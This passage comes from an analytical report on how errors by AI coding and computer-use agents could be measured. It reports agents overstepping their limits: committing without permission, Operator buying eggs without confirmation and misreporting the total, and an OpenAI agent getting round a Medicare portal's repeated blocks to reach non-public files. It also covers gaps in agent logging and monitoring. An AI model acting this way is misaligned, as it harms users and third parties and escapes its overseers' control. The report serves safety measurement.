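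Projects merged 61.5% of agents' closed security pull requests, compared with 77.3% of the others. Most of that gap comes from the mix of agents. Codex opened about 65% of all the pull requests but only about 22% of the security ones, and projects merged about 86% of its work of either kind. The gap was 15 points for Claude Code, 5.9 for Copilot and 3.7 for Devin, while projects merged Codex's and Cursor's security changes slightly more often than their other work. Weighting these gaps by each agent's number of security changes gives a difference of about 4 points instead of 16. This is fairly weak evidence that reviewers distrust agents' security work, and a rejection wouldn't show that the work was unsafe.

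### Leaked secrets

Leaked secrets, such as passwords and keys, are easier to count than security flaws because many have a format that a program can recognise. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, scans public commits on GitHub. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in the 1.94 billion public commits made in 2025. Commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026).

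The 1.5% figure appears to be the number of secrets per 100 commits, since dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits gives 1.48%. If so, a commit with ten keys counts ten times, and the share of commits that leaked anything is lower. The doubling from 1.5% to 3.2% would also mean little if the two figures were calculated differently.

Even if the methods match, the agents' commits may leak more secrets because they are bigger. If a Claude Code commit added twice as many lines as the average commit, its leak rate per line would be about the same. A co-author label also doesn't show who put the secret in the file. A developer could have pasted it in days earlier and then asked the agent to commit everything.

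Secrets leaked in public commits rose by 34% in 2025, but the number of commits rose by 43%, so leaks per commit fell by about 6% while the use of agents was growing quickly. The 34% rise is therefore not evidence that agents made leaks more likely, although other changes, such as better warnings to developers, could have hidden a harmful effect.

An agent can also read a secret without exposing it to outsiders. Akhond and colleagues found 28 posts reporting that a tool had opened files containing secrets and 10 reporting that a secret had leaked. To test one report, they configured Copilot not to open a file of passwords, then asked it for help with a faulty database connection. After two rounds of debugging, Copilot read the file and tried to edit it. This single test shows that the restriction can fail, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

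### Weakened protections

The best estimate of how often agents weaken protections in real use is the rate given earlier, 190 severe cases per 10,000 SWE-chat sessions of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission. That rate doesn't cover access rules.

The evidence on access rules and permission settings is mostly anecdotal. One Reddit user reported that Claude Code, set to ask before every Git commit, began committing without asking later in the same session. Another reported that it had made scripts executable without consent. Siddiq and colleagues' study includes 134 pull requests that changed security settings or compliance files. Projects merged 70% of the closed ones, a higher share than for any other kind of security change. But the researchers classified changes by their main purpose, so they could have counted a change meant to tidy an access rule as an improvement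 even if it accidentally gave everyone access.

A company could directly measure how often its agents weaken security. Its software would save a copy of the access rules, logging settings and required checks before and after each session, then list everything that had become more permissive. Staff would ask each system's owner whether they had agreed to the change. This takes far less reading than a full review of the trace, but it would miss an agent that loosened a rule and restored it before the session ended.

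### From 1,000 changes to one break-in

Suppose a company merges 1,000 agent-written changes of 100 lines each. At SWE-chat's rate of 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 lines, Semgrep would raise 47 new warnings.

| Stage | Number | When the company finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written changes merged | 1,000 | Immediately |
| Warnings from the scanner | 47 | The same day |
| Confirmed flaws among the warnings | 10 | Within a few weeks |
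| Real flaws that the scanner missed | 10 | Perhaps never |
| Flaws left after the team repairs nine of the ten it confirmed | 11 | Perhaps never |
| Remaining flaws that outsiders can reach | 4 | Perhaps never |
| Flaws that somebody exploits | 1 | After 14 months |

The company could truthfully report 47 warnings, 20 flaws or one break-in per 1,000 changes. The break-in came through a page that never checked whether the visitor was allowed to see it. The scanner had missed this flaw, so lowering the warning rate would not have prevented the break-in. Missing checks like this are hard to find by matching patterns, because there may be no suspicious line to match.

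One break-in in 1,000 changes is also consistent with a true rate from 0.03 to 5.6 per 1,000, and a report after six months would have shown a rate of zero. Harm from a flaw can take a long time to appear because the feature has to go live, somebody has to find the flaw, and the victims have to notice the intrusion and trace it to the flaw.

Leaked keys can stay dangerous for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. A key that an agent commits today could cause a loss long after the company has finished counting this year's losses.

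To allow for the delay, a company could follow every change for the same period, such as two years, and leave out changes that are too recent, but the result would describe agents that few people still use. For a more current figure, it could estimate from older changes what share of confirmed flaws lead to a break-in, and apply that share to the confirmed flaws in current work. This assumes attackers have not become quicker at finding flaws, which is doubtful now that they can use AI models too.

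### Published vulnerabilities and their authors

Some flaws eventually appear in public advisories, which warn users about vulnerabilities. To trace a flaw to an agent, researchers usually start from the change that fixed it, find the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines, and check that change for an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author label.

*Vibe Security Radar*, a public list by Georgia Tech's security lab SSLab, attributes 78 published vulnerabilities to AI-written code between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, and rates 43 of them critical or high in severity. The 78 are about 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories the lab scanned, but this isn't a usable rate because only 24% of the advisories, about 11,200, came with a fix and could be traced in the usual way. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*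 that an earlier count of 74 was a lower bound and not a ratio. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, which had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, although the lab could confirm AI involvement in only about 20.

The list also can't show how fast the problem is growing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. As with ROGUE-AI's rising count, wider use or closer attention could explain the increase. OpenClaw accounts for five of the ten most recent entries on the lab's page. The list still ended in March when Panorama checked it after mid-July.

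Without a signature, an agent's commits are very hard to tell from a person's. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tested programs that try to recognise agents' commits after researchers have removed the labels. When agent and human commits were mixed in realistic proportions, people had written at least two-thirds of the commits the programs flagged. The clearest difference was the length of the commit message. The median was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people, though people's messages had been getting longer.

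*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.2%, which seems to contradict this, but its program only had to decide which of five agents had opened a pull request. That is easier than finding a few agents' commits among many human ones. The paper also reports that collections of supposedly human code contain agents' code, which would make agents and people look more alike in any comparison.

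Signatures can also make a person's mistake look like an agent's, because a project may use an agent every day and still contain a flaw that a person wrote. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) therefore separates evidence that a project has adopted an agent from evidence that the agent wrote a particular change.

Some evidence favours the agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that agents' commits came before later human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. The most likely explanation is that developers often give agents maintenance work and bugs to repair. The measure would also miss security flaws that nobody has found and bugs that agents repaired themselves. Agents made most of the verified fixes in the study of follow-up repairs described earlier.

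Editing also makes it harder to tell who introduced a flaw. Suppose an agent writes a page that lists customers' invoices but doesn't check who is requesting them. The developer renames the function, splits it between two files and adds a search box. A line-by-line comparison may credit her with most of the code, although the agent omitted the check. She also read and accepted the code, so the agent isn't solely responsible for the flaw. Even with complete session logs, Baumann and colleagues could unambiguously match only 47.7% of sessions to commits, because one session can contribute to several commits, and several sessions can contribute to one.

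A company can measure how an agent affects the number of security flaws without knowing who wrote each line. It would randomly assign similar tasks to be done with or without the agent, have reviewers who don't know which were which check the finished code, and compare the number of flaws per task. The comparison would need many tasks, and developers might be reluctant to give up their agents for half of them.

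## How often do computer-use agents err on other organisations' websites?

A company that uses a coding agent usually owns the code, so it can compare the project before and after a session. Computer-use agents mostly work on other organisations' websites. If an agent books a hotel room, the hotel holds the record of the booking, and the agent's developer sees at most the pages the agent saw. If the booking is wrong, the guest can't restore an earlier version, as a programmer could with Git, and has to ask the hotel to change it, which the hotel may refuse to do.

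An agent's error may harm someone other than its user or developer. For example, if an agent at a clinic emails a patient's test results to a stranger, the patient may never hear about it.

Websites offer some protection that a command line lacks. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a paper on agent design, points out that graphical applications often have an undo button or ask for confirmation, whereas a destructive shell command takes effect immediately. But it warns that an agent may treat "Confirm Delete" exactly like "Next", in which case asking for confirmation doesn't prevent the error.

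### Wrong items, wrong recipients and restricted pages

Many errors on websites are ordinary mix-ups. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes training environments for computer-use agents, lists errors such as choosing the wrong product, person or place, entering the wrong values, and silently replacing an unavailable item with a similar one. The user has not authorised that replacement and may not discover it until the parcel arrives.

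*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across several applications, gives examples of how small mistakes grow. In one, the agent needed the wage from the user's most recent tax return but looked at the wrong year. In another, it misread a detail on the page and then placed an order that it could not reverse. In a third, it sent a message with added details that its evidence did not support.

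An agent can also get the amount wrong. In one case in Wang and colleagues' collection, from February 2026, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet tried to give away a small sum but sent a large holding of another coin. Headlines valued the gift at between $250,000 and $442,000. That agent used a payment tool, but an agent that types numbers into a bank's web form could make the same mistake.

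An agent might also submit a form twice. If a booking page freezes after the agent clicks "Pay", for example, it could click again and cause the site to take two payments. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents in deliberately disrupted environments, and between 3% and 16.5% of the failed runs in each environment ended in a retry loop. Few of those loops may have involved a payment, so these figures don't measure how often agents place duplicate orders.

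Sometimes the agent does something the user never requested. In February 2025, NZ Herald published a journalist's account of asking Operator, OpenAI's first computer-use product, to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen for US$13.19 and accepted a tip and fees that brought the bill to about US$31. It didn't ask for confirmation first, which OpenAI says it should do before a significant action. It then wrongly reported a total of US$19.68, probably because the checkout page had hidden some of the fees. The shop's records would have shown a normal sale, even though the user hadn't authorised it.

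An agent can also place the correct order but reveal more of the user's personal information than the task needs. *SPILLage* (2026) studies this oversharing in shopping tasks. Of the two agent frameworks it compared, one typically took fewer steps and overshared less often, which the researchers attribute partly to its shorter sessions. An oversharing rate per task will therefore depend on how long the tasks are.

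Finally, an agent can enter a restricted part of a site, for example by using a sign-in that the browser has saved.

The mundane errors on this list rarely appear in the public record. Of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues considered eligible for replication, 17 involved browser agents. They attributed 12 of these to instructions planted in content the agent read, three to high-impact actions taken without a check, and two to agents going beyond the scope of their task. They attributed none to acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong item or recipient. But OpenAI's testing of Operator suggests that such errors were common.

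### Thirteen errors in 100 test tasks

Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI gave the model 100 tasks resembling those it expected from users, such as purchases and managing email. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

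- an email sent to the wrong recipient
- labels wrongly removed from emails in bulk (twice)
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

These figures come from a benchmark of an early model with its safeguards switched off, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The sample is also small, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 21% of tasks for all errors and 2% to 11% for the five more serious ones. Because OpenAI counted errors per task, the result can't be compared with the 0.8% of API actions that Anthropic's classifier judged irreversible.

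OpenAI's main safeguard was to make Operator ask the user before finalising an action such as a purchase or an email. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If they reduced the five serious errors by the same proportion, about one task in 200 would still have ended in a serious error.

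The 90% figure seems optimistic, because a confirmation prevents an error only if the user notices the error. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If Operator's users were no more alert, asking for confirmation in 92% of cases would prevent only about 12.5% of errors, and the error rate would fall from five per 100 tasks to 4.4 instead of 0.5. Shoppers probably do better, since a basket of groceries is easier to check than a shell command, but users could easily miss a single wrong letter in an email address.

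OpenAI also trained Operator's model to refuse banking transactions, and it paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email whenever the user looked away. Real users therefore faced different risks from those in the 100 test tasks.

Later system cards also cover confirmations. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model in 2025, the model asked for confirmation in 94% of cases, and in every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report on confirmations too. However, the confirmation rate doesn't measure how often an agent is about to make a mistake. An agent that always asked but chose the wrong item twice as often would score better and cause more trouble for users who approve without checking.

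### Recent benchmarks

A search of system cards, benchmarks and news reports found no published rate of consequential errors by computer-use agents in real use. The 2026 benchmarks measure how agents handle specific difficulties.

*SEAM* (2026) gave agents tasks that would harm a person if carried out, and the fact that showed this appeared only on a page. When the fact was in the site's own record, the agents reached it in every run and still took the harmful action in 39% or 63% of runs, depending on their configuration. When the fact was in an email that the task didn't require them to open, they almost never opened it, and they took the harmful action in 93% or 99% of runs. Eight of the nine runs that did open the email stopped. The agents also stopped when the user had mentioned the harm in the request and the page confirmed it.

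These results suggest that user confirmation is a weak safeguard for third parties, because the user may never have seen the page that mentions the harm.

Six text-based agents failed 1,841 runs across the seven disrupted test environments mentioned earlier, which included Amazon, Booking and Gmail. In about 62% of those runs (my calculation), the main fault was that the agent accepted a misleading sign of success. In these cases, the trace and the closing message would both indicate that the job was finished, and only the site's record would show that it had failed.

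*BrowserArena* (2025) tested agents on the live web and collected people's comments on each step. The three failures it studied in depth involved solving CAPTCHAs, closing pop-up banners, and navigating directly to a page. An agent that gets stuck on a pop-up wastes the user's time but rarely harms anyone, so an overall failure rate on the live web would greatly overstate the rate of consequential errors.

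### The Medicare portal

In the best-documented case on another organisation's website, the user was OpenAI's own research team rather than a customer. On 18 June 2026, the team was using an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried to get data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the portal blocked the agent repeatedly and the agent found a way around the blocks. It opened public and non-public files. Services Australia, which runs the portal, says the agent also wrote files to an internal server.

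The harm seems to have been limited. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records. It also said its models "took actions we did not intend". Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact relatively minor. But in Jose and Thomas (2026), *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, the researcher Maurice Chiodo called the breach a significant escalation from other recent incidents. Both assessments can be right, since the loss was small but the agent had crossed a boundary that was supposed to hold.

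The case also shows how an error like this can go uncounted. The user was a research team that wanted statistics, so it had no obvious reason to complain. The site's owner didn't notice the breach, and the government is investigating why. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI found it on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, during a wider review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing a mailbox meant for reports of security flaws. The prime minister announced the breach two weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts reveal delays within the Australian government too.

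Early reports also overstated the number of sites affected. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned the agent might have affected three other health and crime statistics sites. Marles later said its activity there looked entirely normal and involved only public information. A researcher counting from the first day's headlines might have recorded four breaches instead of one.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* that tests should look at the methods agents use as well as whether they complete the task. That seems right here, because the agent could have scored full marks on a test that checked only whether it returned correct spending figures.

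Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case offline, with a matched control. In their version, the browser holds a saved sign-in that opens the portal's restricted area, which the agent doesn't need to enter for its task. Agents built on five models entered the area in 14 of 15 sessions with this hazard and in none of the 30 without it. The exception was one of GPT-5.6-luna's three sessions. When the researchers ran that model again, it entered the area in 21 of 30 sessions with the hazard and in none of 60 without it.

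The replication is good evidence that current models will use a sign-in they find, but weaker evidence about what happened in Australia. The government doesn't mention a saved sign-in in its account, so the researchers may have reproduced a different mistake. Their agents also read text instead of screenshots.

The error rate in real use also depends on how often agents reach a restricted page while signed in to an account that can open it, so the 14 in 15 figure doesn't measure that rate. This situation may be common, since people stay signed in to dozens of sites. But users often want the agent to use those sign-ins, for example to reorder something from their usual shop. To count the errors, a researcher would need to know which sign-ins each user meant to share.

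### Matching the trace to the site's record

The most direct way to measure errors on websites is to compare what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the site recorded. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets for 14 March at no more than £60 each and have them sent to her sister. The payment page freezes and the agent clicks again.

| | User's request | Last page in the agent's trace | Venue's record |
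|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 2 | 2 | 4, in two orders |
| Date | 14 March | 14 March | 14 March |
| Price each | Up to £60 | £55 | £55 |
| Sent to | Her sister | Not shown | The user's own address |

From the trace, the job looks complete. The venue's record shows two errors, a duplicate order and the wrong recipient.

Benchmarks already compare a website's final state with the user's request. *EgoUseBench* (2026), for example, tests agents on website tasks where the request can change midway, and a shopping basket must end up with the right items in the right quantities and nothing else. The benchmark doesn't penalise mistakes that the agent corrects before it finishes. This is reasonable for a basket, but in real use an agent might email the wrong person and then the right one, and a check of the final state would miss the first email unless it included the outbox.

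A measurement should therefore count every outside effect, including those the agent later reversed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends checking the trace separately for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item or an enrolment in a service, because nobody can list them all in advance. Attempts to repair the damage should be recorded separately, since a good apology may reduce the harm but the error still happened. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 30 participants judged how well agents responded after doing harm, such as sending a spam email.

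The main obstacle is that site owners hold the records and have little reason to share them. An agent's developer would need agreements with thousands of shops, airlines and public agencies, each with its own format. The user is an easier source because she can usually open her own order history. With her permission, the developer could compare that history with the order number in the trace a day later. This would catch the duplicate tickets, but not a case like Medicare's, where the user had no account that listed what the agent had opened. Neither source would show what the user had wanted if her request was vague.

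### Refunds, follow-up calls and signed requests

Shops could instead track cancellations, refunds and disputed payments, which they already record, but people return things for many reasons. Suppose customers cancel 5% of the orders they place themselves and 6% of those placed by agents. The extra percentage point could come from agents' errors or from the kind of customer who uses an agent. Comparing orders by the same customers with and without an agent would help, although the shop would need about 8,000 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Many errors also never lead to a refund, such as sending a mistaken email or ordering the wrong brand of rice, which the user may simply keep.

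The developer could also choose completed tasks at random and ask users a week later whether they got what they had asked for. If 2,000 users replied and ten reported a serious error, the rate would be 0.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 0.9%. But users who suffered an error may be more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely, the survey would give a rate of about 1% when the true rate was 0.5%. For tasks that affect other people, the developer would also have to contact some of those people, who may not have known that an agent was involved.

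Site owners could do some of this work themselves if they could tell which visitors were agents. They could then count agents' orders to get the denominator for an error rate, and compare agents' cancellations and complaints with those of other customers. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI's agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, but the label that normally identifies a visitor's browser can look like ordinary Chrome, so a shop that checks only the label could count the agent as a person.

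Signatures identify agents only if developers use them and sites check them. Some developers may prefer not to use them, since a site that recognises agents can also block them. Agents that run inside the user's own browser are even harder to distinguish from the user, who may fill in half a form and leave the rest to the agent. Even when a site can identify an agent, nobody may check what it did. A signature on the Medicare agent's requests would have let Services Australia identify the sender, but only after somebody had noticed that something was wrong.

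## Do agent logs record enough to measure errors?

Most ways of counting errors start from an agent's logs. Coding agents can already log in detail what they ran, how long it took and what it cost. These logs are much less informative about whose data a command changed and whether anyone had agreed to the change, and those facts often determine whether an action was an error.

### How a trace fits together

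OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Each span has its own identifier, the identifier of the span that started it, and one shared by every span in the same job. Monitoring software uses these identifiers to arrange the spans into a tree.

Claude Code can export its work in this form. According to Anthropic, each user prompt starts a top-level span, and the model calls and tool calls that follow are its children. A tool call has two children of its own, one for the time spent waiting for permission and one for the execution. In an invented example, a user asks the agent to repair a login page and approves a test run:

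| Span | Started by | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | – | 0 s | 40 s |
| First model call | User's prompt | 0 s | 5 s |
| Tool call: run the tests | User's prompt | 5 s | 25 s |
| Wait for permission | Tool call | 5 s | 12 s |
| Execution | Tool call | 12 s | 25 s |
| Second model call | User's prompt | 25 s | 40 s |

The waiting time is useful evidence of whether a user read a command before approving it. This user took seven seconds, whereas someone who approves a long command in half a second probably hasn't read it. A long wait is harder to interpret because the user may have been away from the desk.

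But if the tests had wiped a live database, the tree would look the same, with an execution span showing a command that ran for 13 seconds and succeeded.

### OpenTelemetry's fields for agents

To compare agents from several companies, a researcher needs their spans to use the same names for the same facts. OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single calls to a model, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers whole agent runs. The main fields for an agent run are:

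| Field | Content | When to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Such as invoking an agent or executing a tool | Always |
| Provider | The company supplying the model, as far as the software can tell | Always |
| Error type | The kind of failure | If the operation failed |
| Agent name and version | Such as "1.0.0" | When available |
| Conversation ID | An identifier shared by all messages in a session | When available |
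| Model requested | The model the software asked for | If available |
| Model that responded | The exact model that answered | Recommended |
| Messages and system instructions | The conversation and the agent's standing orders | Only if the operator opts in |

By default, then, the record of an agent run doesn't include what the user asked for.

The error field marks operations that failed technically, such as by timing out. A command that runs normally but deletes the wrong table has no error type, while a harmless search for a missing file may have one. Counting these technical errors would therefore be a poor way to measure consequential ones.

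The provider field can also be wrong, because some software reaches several companies' models through the same interface. A researcher comparing models should use the name of the model that responded.

The full field list, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, adds the name, identifier, arguments and result of each tool call. It warns that arguments and results may contain sensitive information, and it defines the result only for calls that succeed. Other fields hold an evaluator's score, label and explanation, so a company could store a severity grade beside the action it concerns. But each evaluator sets its own scale, so a score of 1 could be good in one system and bad in another.

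These conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the conventions moved to a separate project in June 2026. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the new project still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. OpenTelemetry also tells makers of existing software to keep using their old version of the conventions by default until the operator chooses otherwise. Two products that follow the conventions may therefore use different names for the same fact.

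Many coding agents don't use these names. Claude Code's spans and events mostly have Anthropic's own names, and Cline, another coding agent, has its own set, according to its documentation. Anyone pooling their logs would have to translate between the names and update the translation with every release.

### What Claude Code exports

Claude Code exports nothing to a company's monitoring system until the company switches the export on, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists further settings that add the text of prompts, responses and commands. The settings determine how much a reviewer could learn about a deletion made through the shell:

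| What the company has switched on | What the record of the deletion contains |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the default) | No exported record |
| Events | A shell command ran and succeeded, with its duration, its size in bytes and the source of its approval |
| Events and tool details | Also the full command |
| Traces and tool content | Also the command's output, up to 60 KB |
| Prompts and responses | Also what the user asked and what the agent reported |

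A reviewer with only the events couldn't distinguish a deletion from a command that lists files. Deletions through an outside tool the user has connected are even harder to identify, because the export replaces the tool's name with a generic label.

Events alone are enough to count tool calls, turns and sessions, which can serve as denominators for error rates. Commits and hours of activity come from counters that the company has to export separately. There is also a session counter, but it goes up again when a user resumes an old session. The session keeps its identifier, so it's better to count distinct identifiers in the events. The prompt event also covers turns that Claude Code starts on its own, so counting prompt events would overstate the number of human requests.

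Some gaps remain even with every logging option turned on. Claude Code records a tool's output only if the call succeeds, so if a script deletes half a folder and then crashes, the log may include an error message but not the output that listed the deleted files. Its general record of tool inputs cuts values longer than 512 characters, although a separate field holds the full shell command. The output record also omits images that the agent reads. Missing images would be a more serious problem for a computer-use agent, because its tool call may be a click at a pair of coordinates, which can't be interpreted without the screenshot.

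Projects can also be missing from the data because a repository's own settings can switch an export off, unless the company has locked that setting. If teams with sensitive systems do this more often than others, the error rate measured from the remaining sessions will be misleading.

### Who approved the action?

Claude Code exports a record of each permission decision and its source. A click on "Yes" has its own label, but the label "config" covers calls allowed by project settings, the user's saved rules, company policy, the current permission mode or an earlier click in the same session, as well as calls to tools that are always safe. The record doesn't show which of these applied.

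The labels also depend on how the agent runs. In an interactive session, if a user permanently approves a kind of command, later matching commands get the "config" label. In non-interactive runs, those later commands are still labeled as human decisions. A company that counted human approvals across both kinds of run would overstate how often people looked at unattended work.

A recorded approval may not match the command that ran, because the permission step can rewrite a command before it runs. The log needs both the original and the rewritten command, or a reviewer could blame the user for approving something they never saw.

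Software updates can also change the figures. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged some failed permission requests as rejections by the user, but it now logs them as "config". A company tracking rejections would see fewer after the update even if its staff behaved the same way.

Anthropic records more about approvals for Cowork, its agent for office work. According to Anthropic, recent versions of the desktop app export the permission mode and the automatic check's verdict, so a reviewer can tell that a model reviewed the call. But Anthropic offers the export only to Team and Enterprise customers, not to people on individual plans, according to its *Monitoring* page for Cowork.

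### Two DROP TABLE commands

The two DROP TABLE commands mentioned at the start show why even a complete record of actions would not be enough to measure errors. *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, a position paper by staff at Bluebear Security, reports the case from one of Bluebear's operational reviews. Three developers on the same team had switched off approval prompts because the prompts interrupted their work. Their development machines held credentials for the production database, and two of their agents deleted tables there while debugging.

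The reviewers had to combine the agents' settings, the session telemetry, the database's query logs and a review after the event before they could judge both deletions authorised and harmless. The underlying records are confidential, so nobody outside can check this judgement, and the paper doesn't claim to show how common such cases are.

An invented pair of sessions shows how little the agent's log contributes to the verdict. In each, an agent runs `DROP TABLE orders_tmp` on a live database:

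| Evidence | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | Command ran without a prompt and succeeded | Command ran without a prompt and succeeded |
| Developer's request | "Rebuild my scratch tables and try again" | "Clear out whatever is slowing the database down" |
| Database's records | The developer created the table that morning | A colleague in finance created it three weeks ago |
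| Owner's account | Rebuilt it within the hour | Spent two days re-entering figures |
| Verdict | Authorised and harmless | Unauthorised, with data loss |

A detector that reads only commands must give both sessions the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding the developer's request helps but doesn't resolve the second case, because the developer could have intended to delete the table without having the right to.

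*The Vulnerability With No CVE* suggests classifying an agent's actions by whether the available evidence supports the claim that they were within its mandate, contradicts it, or leaves the answer unknown. Unknown cases go to review and don't automatically count as violations. The paper also warns that an agent's ability to reach a system doesn't show that anyone authorised it to act there.

### What a measurement needs

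The table compares the facts a reviewer needs with the available log fields. "If switched on" means the default export leaves the fact out.

| Fact | OpenTelemetry's AI fields | Claude Code's export |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action and arguments | Yes | If switched on |
| Result | For successful calls | Success or failure, and most output if switched on |
| State before and after | No | Partly, for file edits and commits |
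| Target environment | No | The repository, if switched on, but not whether a database is live |
| What the credential could reach | No | No |
| What the user authorised | Only as chat text, if switched on | Only as prompt text, if switched on |
| Who approved | No | Partly |
| Later reversal | No | No |
| Agent and model version | When available | The model, for each request |

Companies can attach their own labels, such as a team's name, to Claude Code's records. Each label applies to the whole session, so it can't distinguish a command that reached a test system from a later one that reached the live system.

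Most of the empty cells are for facts about the world outside the agent. If an agent deletes a database table, its software records the command, but the record of who created the table is in the database, and only the table's owner knows whether the loss mattered. More detailed agent logs alone wouldn't fill these cells.

The version fields are the easiest to supply, but the best public data often lacks them. Of the roughly 12,200 editor sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 8,631 don't identify the agent. The SpecStory exports, which make up 72% of all their sessions, don't identify the model. Their data therefore can't show whether one model damages projects more often than another.

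### Why model providers can't always count sessions

An employer that runs an agent can label each session, but the model provider may not see the label. The agent's software typically sends the model the conversation so far, receives a tool call, runs the tool, and then sends a new request with the result added. A session with forty actions can therefore look to the provider like forty separate requests. Unless the software includes a session identifier, the provider has to guess which requests belong together.

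Requests could be matched by their text, since each one normally repeats the conversation before it. But this fails when the software replaces a long conversation with a summary, or when the agent starts a helper with new instructions. Many sessions may also begin with identical text because they come from the same template.

Claude Code is an easier case because Anthropic can see whole sessions. When tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic, it also sends a trace identifier with each model request. By default, it doesn't send this identifier to other providers or through a customer's own proxy. In interactive use, each prompt starts a new top-level span, so the identifier links only the requests in one turn.

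Other software may have no consistent identifier to send. In the issue *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a contributor to Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, says it uses undocumented tags to group its AI calls. Each dashboard therefore needs its own grouping logic, and a recent change introduced a tag that no existing tool reads. The contributor proposes using OpenTelemetry's conversation ID instead.

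Poor linking affects both the numerator and the denominator of an error rate. If an agent makes a mistake in the fifth of forty model calls, the next 35 requests repeat it as part of the conversation. A reviewer who samples requests and looks for errors anywhere in them could count the same mistake many times. Reviewers can avoid this by judging only the newest action in each request.

The denominator is harder to get right. Suppose a provider finds three errors in 400,000 tool calls from 10,000 sessions. If its software starts a new session after every long pause and so counts 25,000 sessions, the measured rate falls from 3 to 1.2 errors per 10,000 sessions, though the rate per call is still correct.

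### Work that leaves the log

Agents often delegate tasks to other agents. Claude Code puts a helper agent's spans beneath the tool call that started the helper, so a reviewer with full traces can follow the work. The helper's summary event records less, mainly its type, running time and number of tool calls. Researchers may lose more detail when they prepare the data. Tang and colleagues merged helpers' output into the main agent's turns, then shortened long turns to between 500 and 5,000 characters. A harmful command in the middle of a long turn might therefore not have reached the model that looked for breakdowns.

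Links between logs can break completely when one product starts another. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, Claude Code accepts a trace identifier from the program that launched it when running non-interactively but ignores the identifier in interactive sessions. An interactive session that another agent started could therefore look like an independent task, which would add to the denominator of the error rate and separate any error from the person who gave the original instruction.

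The user's limits can be lost in the same way. If a user tells one agent not to touch the live system, and that agent asks a second one to "delete the old tables", the second agent's log contains the request but not the restriction. A reviewer who reads only that log would call the deletion authorised.

Agent logs can also omit the effects of shell commands. If an agent runs a cleanup script that deletes 500 files, its log contains one tool call. Claude Code doesn't pass its export settings to the programs it runs, so a database tool launched from the shell won't report to the company's monitoring system unless someone sets that up separately. A scheduled job that the agent creates may do damage after the session has ended.

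*The Vulnerability With No CVE* calls this "unobserved execution reach", meaning that an agent can act through machines or services that don't keep enough evidence to trace its actions back to it. The paper recommends comparing the systems each agent can reach with those that send records, and blocking the unmonitored routes or sending sensitive actions through a monitored gateway. To help measure errors, a company that can't close a gap should at least report how many sessions could have used it.

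### The smallest useful record

A company that already logs actions, arguments, results and versions could make an error rate computable by adding five fields. They only need to cover actions that change something outside the developer's own workspace:

1. **Session:** one identifier for the whole job, passed to helper agents, shell commands and the systems they change.
2. **Target:** the system and object affected, whether it is live, and who owns it.
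3. **Prior state:** what the action removed or replaced, and whether a usable copy existed.
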